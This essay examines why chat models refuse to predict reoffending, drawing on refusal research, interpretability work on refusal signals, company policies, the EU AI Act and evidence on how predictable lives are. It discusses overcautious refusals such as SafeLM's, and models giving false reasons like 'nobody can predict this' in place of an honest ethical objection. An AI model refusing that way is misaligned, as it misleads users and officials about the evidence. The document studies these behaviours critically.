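Small models refused more when the user claimed to be a lawyer, while GPT-4o refused less when the prompt gave it the role of a judge. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one role described the user and the other described the model. A model can't check whether a user is a lawyer, and people who want to get around safety training often invent such credentials. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. They also suggest that a justification marks a request as sensitive, since people rarely explain why they want something ordinary, such as a recipe.

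The words themselves could also affect whether a model refuses. Mentioning a court or a client makes the prompt more like a question about crime or legal advice, which models often treat cautiously, even if the user claims no authority. A model might also refuse because its prediction would inform a decision about a person. If a judge will use the prediction to decide on bail, a wrong answer could keep the man in jail, so a true statement of purpose can be a good reason to refuse. The same judge might get an answer when checking an old case whose outcome is already known.

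An experiment on reoffending could distinguish between these explanations by changing only one sentence in the prompt and keeping the defendant and the question the same. Each row of the table compares two versions of the prompt, and the last column gives the result that would support the explanation.

| Explanation | Versions to compare | Supporting result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models distrust claims of authority | "I am a judge" and "You are a judge" | More refusals when the user claims the role |
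| Legal vocabulary triggers caution | "I am a judge" and "I live near a court" | Both raise refusals by a similar amount |
| Any personal introduction triggers caution | "I am a judge" and "I am a baker" | Both raise refusals by a similar amount |
| The consequences matter | A judge deciding on bail and a judge reviewing a closed case | More refusals for the bail decision |

Each version would need several wordings, because rewording changed the results so much for Apertus. The prompt should also leave out the answer hint that Mallari and colleagues used, because it may have kept refusals too rare to study. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 2%, a researcher would need about 2,300 descriptions per version, but a rise from 10% to 20% would require only about 200. Using the same defendants in every version should reduce both numbers.

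The reasons given in the refusals would be a further, weaker check. If the consequences matter, the bail version should produce more refusals that give ethical reasons and mention the defendant's freedom. If the extra refusals come from doubt about the claim, they should more often cite policy or give no reason.

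## Why models decline: training, company rules and law

A chat model may decline to predict reoffending because of its initial training text, the example replies it later learned to imitate, the ratings then used to adjust it, or a filter outside the model. Company rules and, in Europe, the law affect what developers train for and what users may do, but neither acts on the model directly.

### How a model learns to decline

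Base models learn from text in which people, and lately chatbots, turn down requests. Some developers deliberately add more such text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, whose creators used language models to turn web pages with high harmfulness scores into dialogues where an assistant declines a user's request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a related method made base models safer before any further training, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in one variant.

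The same paper gives an example of this habit going wrong. SafeLM, a model from this line of work, declined a request about a trip to Japan, saying that a Shakespearean style was "not appropriate" for it. The refusal probably didn't come from any principle, even though the stated reason sounds like one.

After pretraining, developers train the model on example replies. For a request x and an example reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this sum:

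−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token, based on everything before it. If the example begins with "I" and the model gives "I" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At 90%, it adds 0.1. The sum measures only how closely the model reproduces the example, so a model trained on "Nobody can know what this man will do" learns to produce that sentence whether or not it is true, and whether or not the model could have made a decent guess.

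Even when refusals make up only about 5% of a model's training examples, the model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to earlier work cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026).

The next stage of training uses ratings. In a common method, raters compare two replies to the same request, and a second model learns from their choices to score replies by how likely raters are to prefer them. The developer then trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Raters might well prefer a modest "nobody can know" to both a blunt "yes" and a lecture about fairness. If so, training would favor saying that prediction is impossible because it sounds tactful, regardless of how well the model could predict the outcome.

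Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, because companies rarely publish the examples and ratings behind their chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as one reason refusals in released models are hard to explain. The results vary. For example, one older Mistral model complied with about 70% of the requests in a test of harmful prompts.

A filter outside the model can also stop a reply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that real-time safeguards may block or limit outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse. Blank output doesn't prove that a filter stopped the reply, because Mistral NeMo produced blank output without any moderation mechanisms.

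### Refusal in base models

Models can refuse harmful requests even before the later training, which researchers had commonly assumed was the only source of refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

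Two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, may have learned to refuse from chatbot text. Their developers trained them after ChatGPT came out, so the web text could have included its refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that the developers may have filtered the text or added synthetic examples. These explanations don't work for the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, which still refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, the chat model built from it, were long and moralistic.

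The layout of the prompts probably explains much of this. The team presented each request as a line from a user, followed by the label "assistant", so the base model had to write the assistant's reply. Assistants in ordinary text sometimes refuse requests. A further test, described in the comments, used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests in the simple layout. When the prompt also introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. Some of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't fulfil it.

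So a model can reply that it is unable to help with a harmful request before anyone has trained it to refuse. The exact rates are less reliable, because the team identified refusals by their opening phrases and small edits to a base model's prompt can change its replies a lot. Nobody appears to have run the same test with questions about defendants, and Ganguli and colleagues' experiment with base models couldn't record refusals.

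### Whether "I won't" and "I don't know" share an internal signal

A model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of numbers. Here, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, a signal is the difference in average activity between prompts to decline and prompts to answer. Researchers compare two signals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In a model with 2,560 numbers per layer, two random directions would usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

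In *Two Refusals or One?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Aaliyan found that the signals for refusing harmful requests and for lacking knowledge were almost unrelated in Llama 3.1 8B. Their similarity averaged 0.05 across layers and never exceeded 0.18. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. When an intervention sharply reduced Llama's safety refusals, the model still admitted ignorance about as often as before (82% before, 88% after).

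Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and form the same within each set. For example, a user might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which no model could know, or of a real private individual, which a model shouldn't reveal. The other two prompts were close variants that a model could properly answer. In six versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the two signals had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

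The matched topics may explain much of this difference. Son and colleagues chose sensitive areas such as personal data and cybersecurity, so asking for an invented person's phone number may trigger some of the same caution as asking for a real one. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) matched the wording within each kind of prompt but not between kinds. Its questions about invented things were trivia, such as who wrote a nonexistent novel, while its harmful requests were for things like lock-picking instructions. In a small Qwen model the similarity was 0.19, which is low but well above chance. A question about reoffending combines a sensitive subject with missing knowledge, so it is probably closer to Son and colleagues' prompts, for which the similarity was high.

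Son and colleagues also found that the two kinds of refusal differed mostly in the model's final layers. The part they shared made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The part that differed made "presently" more likely in one direction and "legal" and "privacy" more likely in the other. The team concludes that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds, though the two steps may not be so distinct, since a smaller difference was already present in earlier layers. In one published example, strengthening one of the later signals shifted the reply towards missing information, and strengthening the other shifted it towards safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible result with eleven kinds of refusal. Each had its own signal, and the choice of signal mainly affected how a model refused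 rather than whether it did.

These signals can also produce false statements. Lim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), and the model could normally answer such questions. When they turned up the signal for not knowing, it replied that there was no record of any such person. When they turned up the refusal signal instead, it said it couldn't provide information on that.

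Models make the reverse mistake without any interference. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave 11 models math and coding problems that have no valid answer, such as dividing by zero. A single internal signal separated the impossible problems from the solvable ones very well, yet the models often answered the impossible ones. That signal was nearly unrelated to the one for safety refusal (0.09). A model that answers "yes" about a defendant may therefore still have internally classified the question as having no good answer.

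### What the signals could show about sincerity

A person who says "nobody can know" is sincere if they believe it. The closest test for a model is whether its stated reason matches what caused the reply. When a model gives that answer about the man charged with grand theft, a researcher could measure both the safety signal and the signal for not knowing. If the first were strong and the second weak, the stated reason would probably not be the real one. The opposite pattern would support the stated reason.

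The result could still be misleading, because words such as "felony" and "theft" might raise the safety signal even when the model refuses because information is missing. To check for this, the researcher would need to compare defendants with similar charges, some whom the model judges and some whom it declines to judge. If the two signals overlap as much as Son and colleagues found, both might rise together, and the researcher couldn't tell which reason caused the refusal. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which only the developer has for ChatGPT or Claude.

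Even a clear signal for not knowing wouldn't show that the model is right. It may have learned from its training text that human behavior is unpredictable, and repeat this sincerely but wrongly when it could predict better than chance.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

Another approach is to ask the model in advance whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models this way on 300 requests, each in three wordings, covering ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

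| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answered | Requests it usually refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, where a model refused some of the three wordings but not others. Two of the three had the same outcome, so always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better or barely better than that, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

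The high overall figures may not show self-knowledge either. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the next level up. If they answered all milder requests and refused all those at the top level, predicting an answer for the lower three levels and a refusal for the upper two would be right about 93% of the time. A model, or anyone else, could reach that score by judging how harmful each request looks.

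In the main results, partial refusals count as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

Predicting crime was not among the ten topics. Adding a photo was enough to make GPT-4o refuse most of the time, so questions about defendants may well be near the boundary between answering and refusing for some models. Researchers would need to count refusals in actual replies to know the rate.

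### What companies forbid users to do

Usage policies set rules for the people who use a model, and users who break them can lose access. Developers write separate instructions for the model itself. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside summary, dates Anthropic's current rules to November 12, 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

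| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting crime | Bans predicting a person's risk of offending based solely on personal traits or profiling | Bans predictive policing | Has no specific rule |
| Criminal justice decisions | Requires human review of high-stakes actions, and its own approval for law enforcement uses | Bans making or suggesting decisions on matters such as detention, sentencing and early release | Requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm someone's rights |
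| Profiling | Bans classifying people by social behavior or personal traits | Bans scoring people's trustworthiness or social behavior without notice or consent | Bans tracking people without consent |
| Exceptions | Approves some partners case by case | Allows anonymized analysis, legal research and journalism if they don't serve a banned purpose | May make exceptions for educational or scientific work |

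Anthropic's rule on criminal justice is the strictest. The policy bans sentencing recommendations outright, even if a qualified person reviews them and the user discloses that AI was involved. Anthropic requires those two safeguards for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The company may, however, agree on different terms with some government customers.

The scope of OpenAI's ban depends on the word "solely". Dressel and Farid's descriptions include age and sex, which are personal traits, but also the current charge and earlier convictions, which are records of events. A prediction from these facts arguably falls outside the ban, although predicting a person's future from a short file could itself count as profiling. The rules for researchers are also a little unclear. OpenAI permits research and benchmarking in its rules on training models, but elsewhere bans "unsolicited safety testing",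 which a cautious reader might take to cover a study of refusals.

A prompt usually doesn't contain enough information to determine which rule applies. A student using the anonymized Broward data and a parole board deciding a live case could send Claude the same prompt, and Anthropic would probably allow the student's use but ban the board's. A model's answer or refusal therefore doesn't show whether the company permits the use.

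### What companies tell the model

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described it as covering every reason for which OpenAI intends a model to refuse, and stressed people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. The October 2025 version lists several goals, including preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (*Model Spec*, 2025). Refusing to call a real man a future criminal could serve both goals, although only the first is likely to appear in the refusal.

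OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. Harm minimization might be a reason to decline a question about a defendant, but honesty would not allow the model to claim, without grounds, that answering is impossible.

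Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version treats an unhelpful reply as a drawback and warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. Claude should say openly when it is declining, though it need not always explain why, and should express no more confidence than it has. By that standard, Claude can honestly refuse with "I won't predict this", but should say "Nobody can predict this" only if it has good reason to think so.

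These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Only tests of a model can show whether training made it behave that way.

### The European ban

OpenAI's rule on predicting crime closely follows Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* explains to customers which practices the Act bans. The article bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban covers selling a system for that purpose as well as using one, and has applied since February 2, 2025. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

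The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. This exemption suits a detective with evidence about a burglary better than a judge estimating whether someone will reoffend in the next two years.

A tool for predicting reoffending is more likely to be lawful because it doesn't rely solely on profiling. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis, and it imposes duties on them instead of banning them. Article 5(1)(d) binds the companies and people who supply and use AI systems. It doesn't require a chat model to refuse, but training a model to decline is one way for a company to reduce its legal risk.

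### Whether models should decline

The most serious reason for declining is due process. A defendant can't cross-examine a chat model as they could a witness, and the model's stated reasons for a prediction may not be what produced it. The preamble to the AI Act ties the European ban to the presumption of innocence, on the view that authorities should judge people by what they have actually done. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* call for human judgment and accountability in high-consequence law enforcement settings. The better reply to this objection is that nobody's liberty depends on a student's question about decade-old arrests. Another reply, that a judge's hunch is no easier to examine, is weaker because a bad alternative doesn't make the model's prediction fair.

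Concern about the kind of bias Mallari and colleagues found is another reason for models to decline. But refusing hides a model's bias without removing it, and refusing unevenly is also a form of bias.

Another reason to decline is the risk of misuse. A landlord or an employer can ask a chatbot about someone's future in seconds, without the training or oversight that should accompany a court's risk tool. The landlord could make much the same crude guess from the criminal record alone, but may trust it more than it deserves when a chatbot states it fluently, so declining probably does some good.

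Refusals also deprive researchers of data. They can use base models and open models instead, but the results may not apply to the chatbots most people use. Special access would be a better remedy. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life sciences professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, and a similar program could cover research on criminal justice.

Critics can also object that refusing by default ignores context, so that a student and a parole board get the same reply. The usual defense is that if the answer depended on the stated purpose, people could lie to get it. This defense is strong for requests about weapons, where one successful lie could be disastrous. It is weaker for predictions about people, because a landlord who lies to get a prediction about a tenant gains only a poor guess. A company could also verify a researcher's identity outside the conversation, so that the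 model would not have to judge it.

None of the arguments for declining justifies giving a false reason. Users know to look elsewhere when a model openly declines to predict. But if the answer is "nobody can predict this", an official may wrongly conclude that other evidence about the defendant's risk is worthless too.

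## Is it true that reoffending cannot be predicted?

"Reoffending cannot be predicted" can mean that nobody can be certain what one person will do, that no method does better than chance, or that no method is accurate enough to act on. For the Broward defendants, the first claim is true and the second is false. The third depends on how the prediction would be used.

### Better than chance but often wrong

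Of the 1,000 defendants in Dressel and Farid's experiment, 476 had a new arrest within two years. Someone who knew only that number would do best by always answering "no", which would be right 52.4% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The lay participants averaged about 63%, and the majority answer of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 defendants, an accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so COMPAS's accuracy was roughly eight standard errors above that of always answering "no".

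Dressel and Farid also found that a formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS. So the short description of a defendant already contains most of the information COMPAS can use.

A method can beat chance and still get a third of people wrong. Suppose, for example, that the 1,000 defendants fall into two groups and someone knows each group's exact risk.

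| Group | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk (65%) | 420 | 273 | 147 |
| Lower risk (35%) | 580 | 203 | 377 |

Predicting "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second gives 650 right answers (273 + 377) and 350 wrong ones. These errors occur even though both probabilities are correct, because a 65% risk of arrest leaves a 35% chance of no arrest. Answering "no" for everyone would have produced 476 errors, so knowing the groups removes about a quarter of them, but it still leads to wrong predictions for the 147 people in the higher-risk group who had no new arrest.

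The comparison with chance also depends on the outcome being predicted. Only 11% of these defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so always predicting "no" would be right 89% of the time. A tool with 85% accuracy would make more errors than that, although it might still be useful for ranking people by risk.

### When a rough prediction is good enough

A judge who considers wrongful jailing four times as bad as wrongful release needs a risk of reoffending above 80% to justify jail. Nobody in the invented example has a risk that high, so the prediction would not change any of the judge's decisions.

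Suppose a probation office has 420 places on a voluntary job program and wants to reach people who would be arrested again. Handing out the places at random would reach about 200 of them. Offering the places to the higher-risk group would reach 273, so the prediction is quite valuable to the probation office even though it is useless to the judge.

In a much harsher use of risk scores, a Louisiana law lets an algorithm bar thousands of prisoners from a chance at early release, according to ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025). One of them, Calvin Alexander, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had kept a clean disciplinary record, taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. The algorithm rated him a moderate risk, which made him ineligible for parole. The objection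 that reoffending is too unpredictable to act on is strong here, because the score overrides everything a parole board might learn about the person.

Rough predictions can also help prisoners. In an earlier study of a parole board, Laqueur and Copus used an algorithm to estimate the risk of the people the board had kept in prison. They concluded that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. This estimate involves some extrapolation, because nobody could observe what those people would have done if released. But if it is roughly right, the board, using its own judgment, kept many low-risk people in prison, and declining to use any prediction would have left them there.

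Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should decide which legal tasks to hand to AI by using tests that resemble real use, and that people are most prone to overoptimism about the tasks that would change the legal profession most, because those are the hardest to evaluate. Accuracy on the Broward file falls well short of such a test because it doesn't show how a judge would respond to the prediction, or whether the prediction would lead to better decisions than the judge makes alone. Ganguli and colleagues add that datasets of this kind often contain errors and biases that make them a poor basis for claims about real-world impact.

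### How predictable lives are in general

The best-known evidence that life outcomes are hard to predict comes from outside criminal justice. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition with results published in 2020, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, such as school grades and eviction, using detailed survey data from the child's birth to age 9. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a four-variable formula designed by an expert.

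Six outcomes might be an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The team, based mainly at Princeton, started from more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They used separate parts of the data to train the models, pick the best one and score it, so that a model that did well by chance on one set of families would not look better than it was. The results so far come from 2,121 families, half of the available sample. The other half is being kept for a final check.

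The team measured predictability with R², which compares a model's errors with those of a simple guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model gives a probability, and the error is the difference between that probability and what happened (1 or 0). The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The table compares a few of the results with those of a much simpler model that used only one fact about each family.

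| Outcome at age 15 | Best model | One fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height, as measured | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| School grades | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Ever stopped by the police, by the teenager's account | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delinquent behavior, by the teenager's account | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The thousands of models often predicted little better than the single fact. The median gain was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the single fact did better. This fits Dressel and Farid's finding that two inputs were enough to match COMPAS.

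R² and accuracy are on very different scales, so predictions can have a low R² and still be right more often than chance. In the invented example with two groups of defendants, predictions that are right 65% of the time have an R² of 0.09. For an outcome that splits evenly, an R² of 0.05 could come from predictions that are right about 61% of the time. The low scores in the Princeton study therefore don't contradict the 65% accuracy of COMPAS, and they aren't evidence that prediction is no better than chance. For police stops, the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero.

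The study also differs from courtroom risk assessment because it predicts the lives of teenagers from facts about them at age 9 or earlier, whereas a risk tool usually assesses an adult with a recent charge. The table doesn't include rearrest as an outcome. Cantrell and colleagues say their findings neither support nor oppose the use of predictive models in any particular policy area.

### Whether better data would raise the limit

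A low benchmark score can mean that an outcome is unpredictable, or that researchers had too little data or the wrong data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) makes this point about the Fragile Families Challenge, arguing that a benchmark score measures performance on one dataset and one prediction problem. To conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, researchers must also rule out explanations such as small samples and important facts that nobody recorded.

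One good fact can improve a prediction substantially. In the Princeton study, the best single predictor of a teenager's height was sex, with an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised the R² to 0.62, the same as the best of the thousands of complex models. Cantrell and colleagues also cite research on births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a huge government register, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children.

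The equivalent for reoffending might be whether a prisoner has a job and a home waiting, or what he says about his plans. COMPAS already includes some questions of this sort without predicting much more accurately than a formula with two inputs, so more questions alone may not help. Larger samples would help, but with diminishing returns.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even with a complete file, because some causes haven't happened yet. A man who leaves prison with a job may lose it in the fourth month, and no fact available on the day of his release would reveal that. Arrest also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Predictions over shorter periods should be easier because fewer such events can intervene, and Cantrell and colleagues note that tools in social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, compared with six years in their study. But unlike the Princeton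 models, those tools must predict outcomes in a later period than the one they learned from, and patterns can change in the meantime.

So nobody knows how high the limit on accuracy is. There is good evidence that existing tools are wrong about a third of the time for the Broward defendants, but not that nobody could ever do better.

### What language models achieve when they answer

Mallari and colleagues tested three chat models on the Broward defendants, and on average the models were less than two percentage points behind COMPAS. Base models in 2022 did nearly as well. So a reply such as "as a language model, I can't predict this" would have been false for these models if it meant that their guesses were worthless.

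The models may have been trained on the answers, because the Broward file has been public since 2016. Kapoor and colleagues describe how GPT-4 solved most problems that a programming website published before the model's training cutoff but failed on later ones. But memorization probably doesn't explain the Broward results, since a model that had memorized many of the outcomes should have beaten COMPAS easily.

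The most encouraging result comes from Laqueur and Copus, who tested seven language models on transcripts of 113 parole hearings. One of them, GPT-5, predicted arrests better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases, using 91 variables from administrative records. GPT-5 had no training on arrest outcomes for this task.

In the comparison, GPT-5 could read what the prisoner and the board said, while the statistical model had only the records. GPT-5 may have done better because the transcripts contain useful facts that the records lack, which would support the argument for better data. Testing a statistical model on facts extracted from the same transcripts would help show how much of GPT-5's advantage came from the transcripts and how much from its skill at interpreting them.

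The abstract gives the ranking without accuracy figures or margins of error, but the sample size limits how precise the result can be. If GPT-5 were right about 70% of the 113 people, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same people can be more precise, because only the cases where they disagree matter. If GPT-5 and the other method disagreed on 30 people, GPT-5 would have to be right about at least 21 of them, a lead of 12 people or 11 percentage points, to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

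Picking the best model after seeing the scores adds to the uncertainty. If seven models each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 76% on 113 cases by luck. Real models make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller. Even so, a second set of transcripts would be a better test of GPT-5 than the set on which it stood out.

Because GPT-5's stated reasons don't match its predictions, the predictions are less suitable for a hearing, where a prisoner needs to know which facts counted against him. The mismatch doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

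*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) describes a much less successful attempt. The paper tests whether a language model's predictions can make the results of experiments more precise. One of its three tests used a natural experiment in which a court in Washington, D.C., had randomly assigned judges to 1,003 people facing drug charges. The outcome was whether a person was arrested again within four years.

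The team used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. When they asked about each defendant separately, it predicted that none would reoffend. They then showed it pairs of defendants and asked which was more likely to get arrested again. They asked about every pair in both orders, because the model slightly favored whichever defendant came first. Each defendant's score was the share of comparisons in which the model picked that defendant.

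The scores had a correlation of −0.02 with actual arrests, which is effectively zero, and they added nothing useful to a statistical model. This seems to be because the language model relied heavily on criminal history, which didn't predict new arrests in this group. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with having an earlier felony conviction. Age was the best predictor, though a weak one, with younger defendants more likely to be arrested again. The language model's scores rose slightly with age, perhaps because older people have had more time to build up a record.

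The model might still do better than chance when comparing two defendants picked at random. To save time and to look for new information, the team compared people only within groups of about 100 for whom a statistical model had forecast similar risks. That removed the easiest comparisons, such as a teenager against a 60-year-old. The same general approach worked much better for scientific papers, where the model's scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 with the number of citations. So the model could make useful predictions when the text contained useful information, but a general rule about criminal records didn't hold in the group of defendants it compared.

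Farber's HCR-20 pilot used fictional offenders, so it can't show how accurate the models are, because there were no real outcomes to compare with their predictions. The chatbots agreed with one another more than the human experts agreed among themselves. This consistency is useful, but three chatbots that learned from similar text could easily make the same mistake. The chatbots gave more weight to history and other fixed facts, as gpt-4o-mini did with the Washington defendants, while the human experts paid more attention to recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation.

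### Judging the flat statement

The following invented replies show how a model might decline to say whether the man charged with grand theft will get arrested again.

| Invented reply | Assessment |
| --- | --- |
| "Nobody can be certain what he'll do." | True |
| "Any answer would be a coin toss." | False as a general claim about defendants like those in Broward County |
| "A guess this rough shouldn't decide whether he goes to jail." | A reasonable opinion about how to use a prediction |
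| "Nobody can predict this." | True or false, depending on which of the other three it means |

The last reply is the most misleading because a reader can accept it in the first sense and then act on it in the second. GPT-4o's refusal in the study by Mallari and colleagues has a similar problem. It ends, "I cannot definitively predict future behavior", which is true, but the model was asked only for its best guess, yes or no. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to refuse, since the model can give a tentative answer.

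The claim that reoffending cannot be predicted is more accurate when someone asks for more than anyone could supply, such as which month a man will reoffend or what he will steal. It is also fair when the description contains almost no information, or when someone insists on knowing about crime rather than arrest, since there is no record of undetected crimes to check the answer against. Lowe and colleagues found that their model sometimes refused when the two people or papers in a pair were extremely similar, which is a sensible time to decline. But it would often answer if they repeated the question, so even those refusals didn't reflect a firm limit on what it could do.

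For the man charged with grand theft, a more accurate reply would give a rough probability and warn that such estimates are wrong about many individuals. A model might still have good ethical reasons to withhold the estimate, for instance if a landlord were asking. In that case, the honest explanation is that the estimate could do harm. If the model instead said "Nobody can predict this", it would be giving the landlord a factual claim he could not easily check in place of a moral objection he could argue with.

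The Princeton results suggest a way to detect this substitution. How often a teenager eats fruit or vegetables was about as hard to predict as whether the police had ever stopped them, with an R² of 0.05 for both. A researcher could give a model the same childhood facts and ask for both predictions. If it guessed about the vegetables but replied that nobody could predict the police stop, low predictability would not explain the difference. The model might still have learned, mistakenly, that crime is especially unpredictable. To check, the researcher could ask in a separate conversation how accurate tools like COMPAS are. If the model answered that they are right about two-thirds of the time, ignorance of the evidence would be unlikely to explain its claim that nobody can predict reoffending.

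## What missing and forced answers do to measurement

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model about 1,000 defendants and gets 800 predictions. Researchers usually drop the other 200 and report the share of "yes" among the rest. That share describes all 1,000 only if the model would have said "yes" equally often for the 200 it declined. If it declined mostly close calls, or mostly people it would likely have called dangerous, the reported share is wrong, and adding more defendants won't correct it.

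### The range that missing answers allow

Let r be the share of non-answers and p the share of "yes" among the answers. Let q be the share of the non-answers that would have been "yes", which nobody knows. The share of "yes" across everyone is then:

p(1 − r) + qr

Dropping the non-answers means reporting p instead of the full share. The error is r(p − q), which is zero only if no answers are missing or q equals p. Since q must be between 0 and 1, the full share lies between p(1 − r) and p(1 − r) + r. The width of this range is r, the share of missing answers.

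In this invented example, a researcher asks about 1,000 defendants in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A minus B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-answers (r) | 20% | 5% | |
| "Yes" among answers (p) | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| "Yes" if every non-answer counts as "no" | 48% | 47.5% | 0.5 points |
| Lowest and highest possible "yes" | 48% to 68% | 47.5% to 52.5% | −4.5 to 20.5 points |

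The lowest possible gap is group A's minimum minus group B's maximum (48 − 52.5), and the highest is group A's maximum minus group B's minimum (68 − 47.5). So one researcher could report a 10-point bias against group A and another almost none, from the same replies. The extremes are unlikely because each requires all of one group's missing answers to go one way and all of the other's to go the opposite way, but the replies alone can't rule them out. Sampling error adds further uncertainty of about 3 points either way to each group's share.

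According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case ranges on surveys with missing data in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski later revived them. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that weak assumptions can win wide agreement but usually give a range, while a single figure may depend on assumptions that people dispute.

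### Narrowing the range

Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" if the gaps have no systematic cause, as when a network fault loses one reply in ten regardless of the defendant. Ignoring these gaps is harmless. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which had language models fill in questionnaires about learning, also explains a weaker condition, "missing at random". The gaps then have a cause related to the answers, but the researcher has recorded that cause and can adjust for it.

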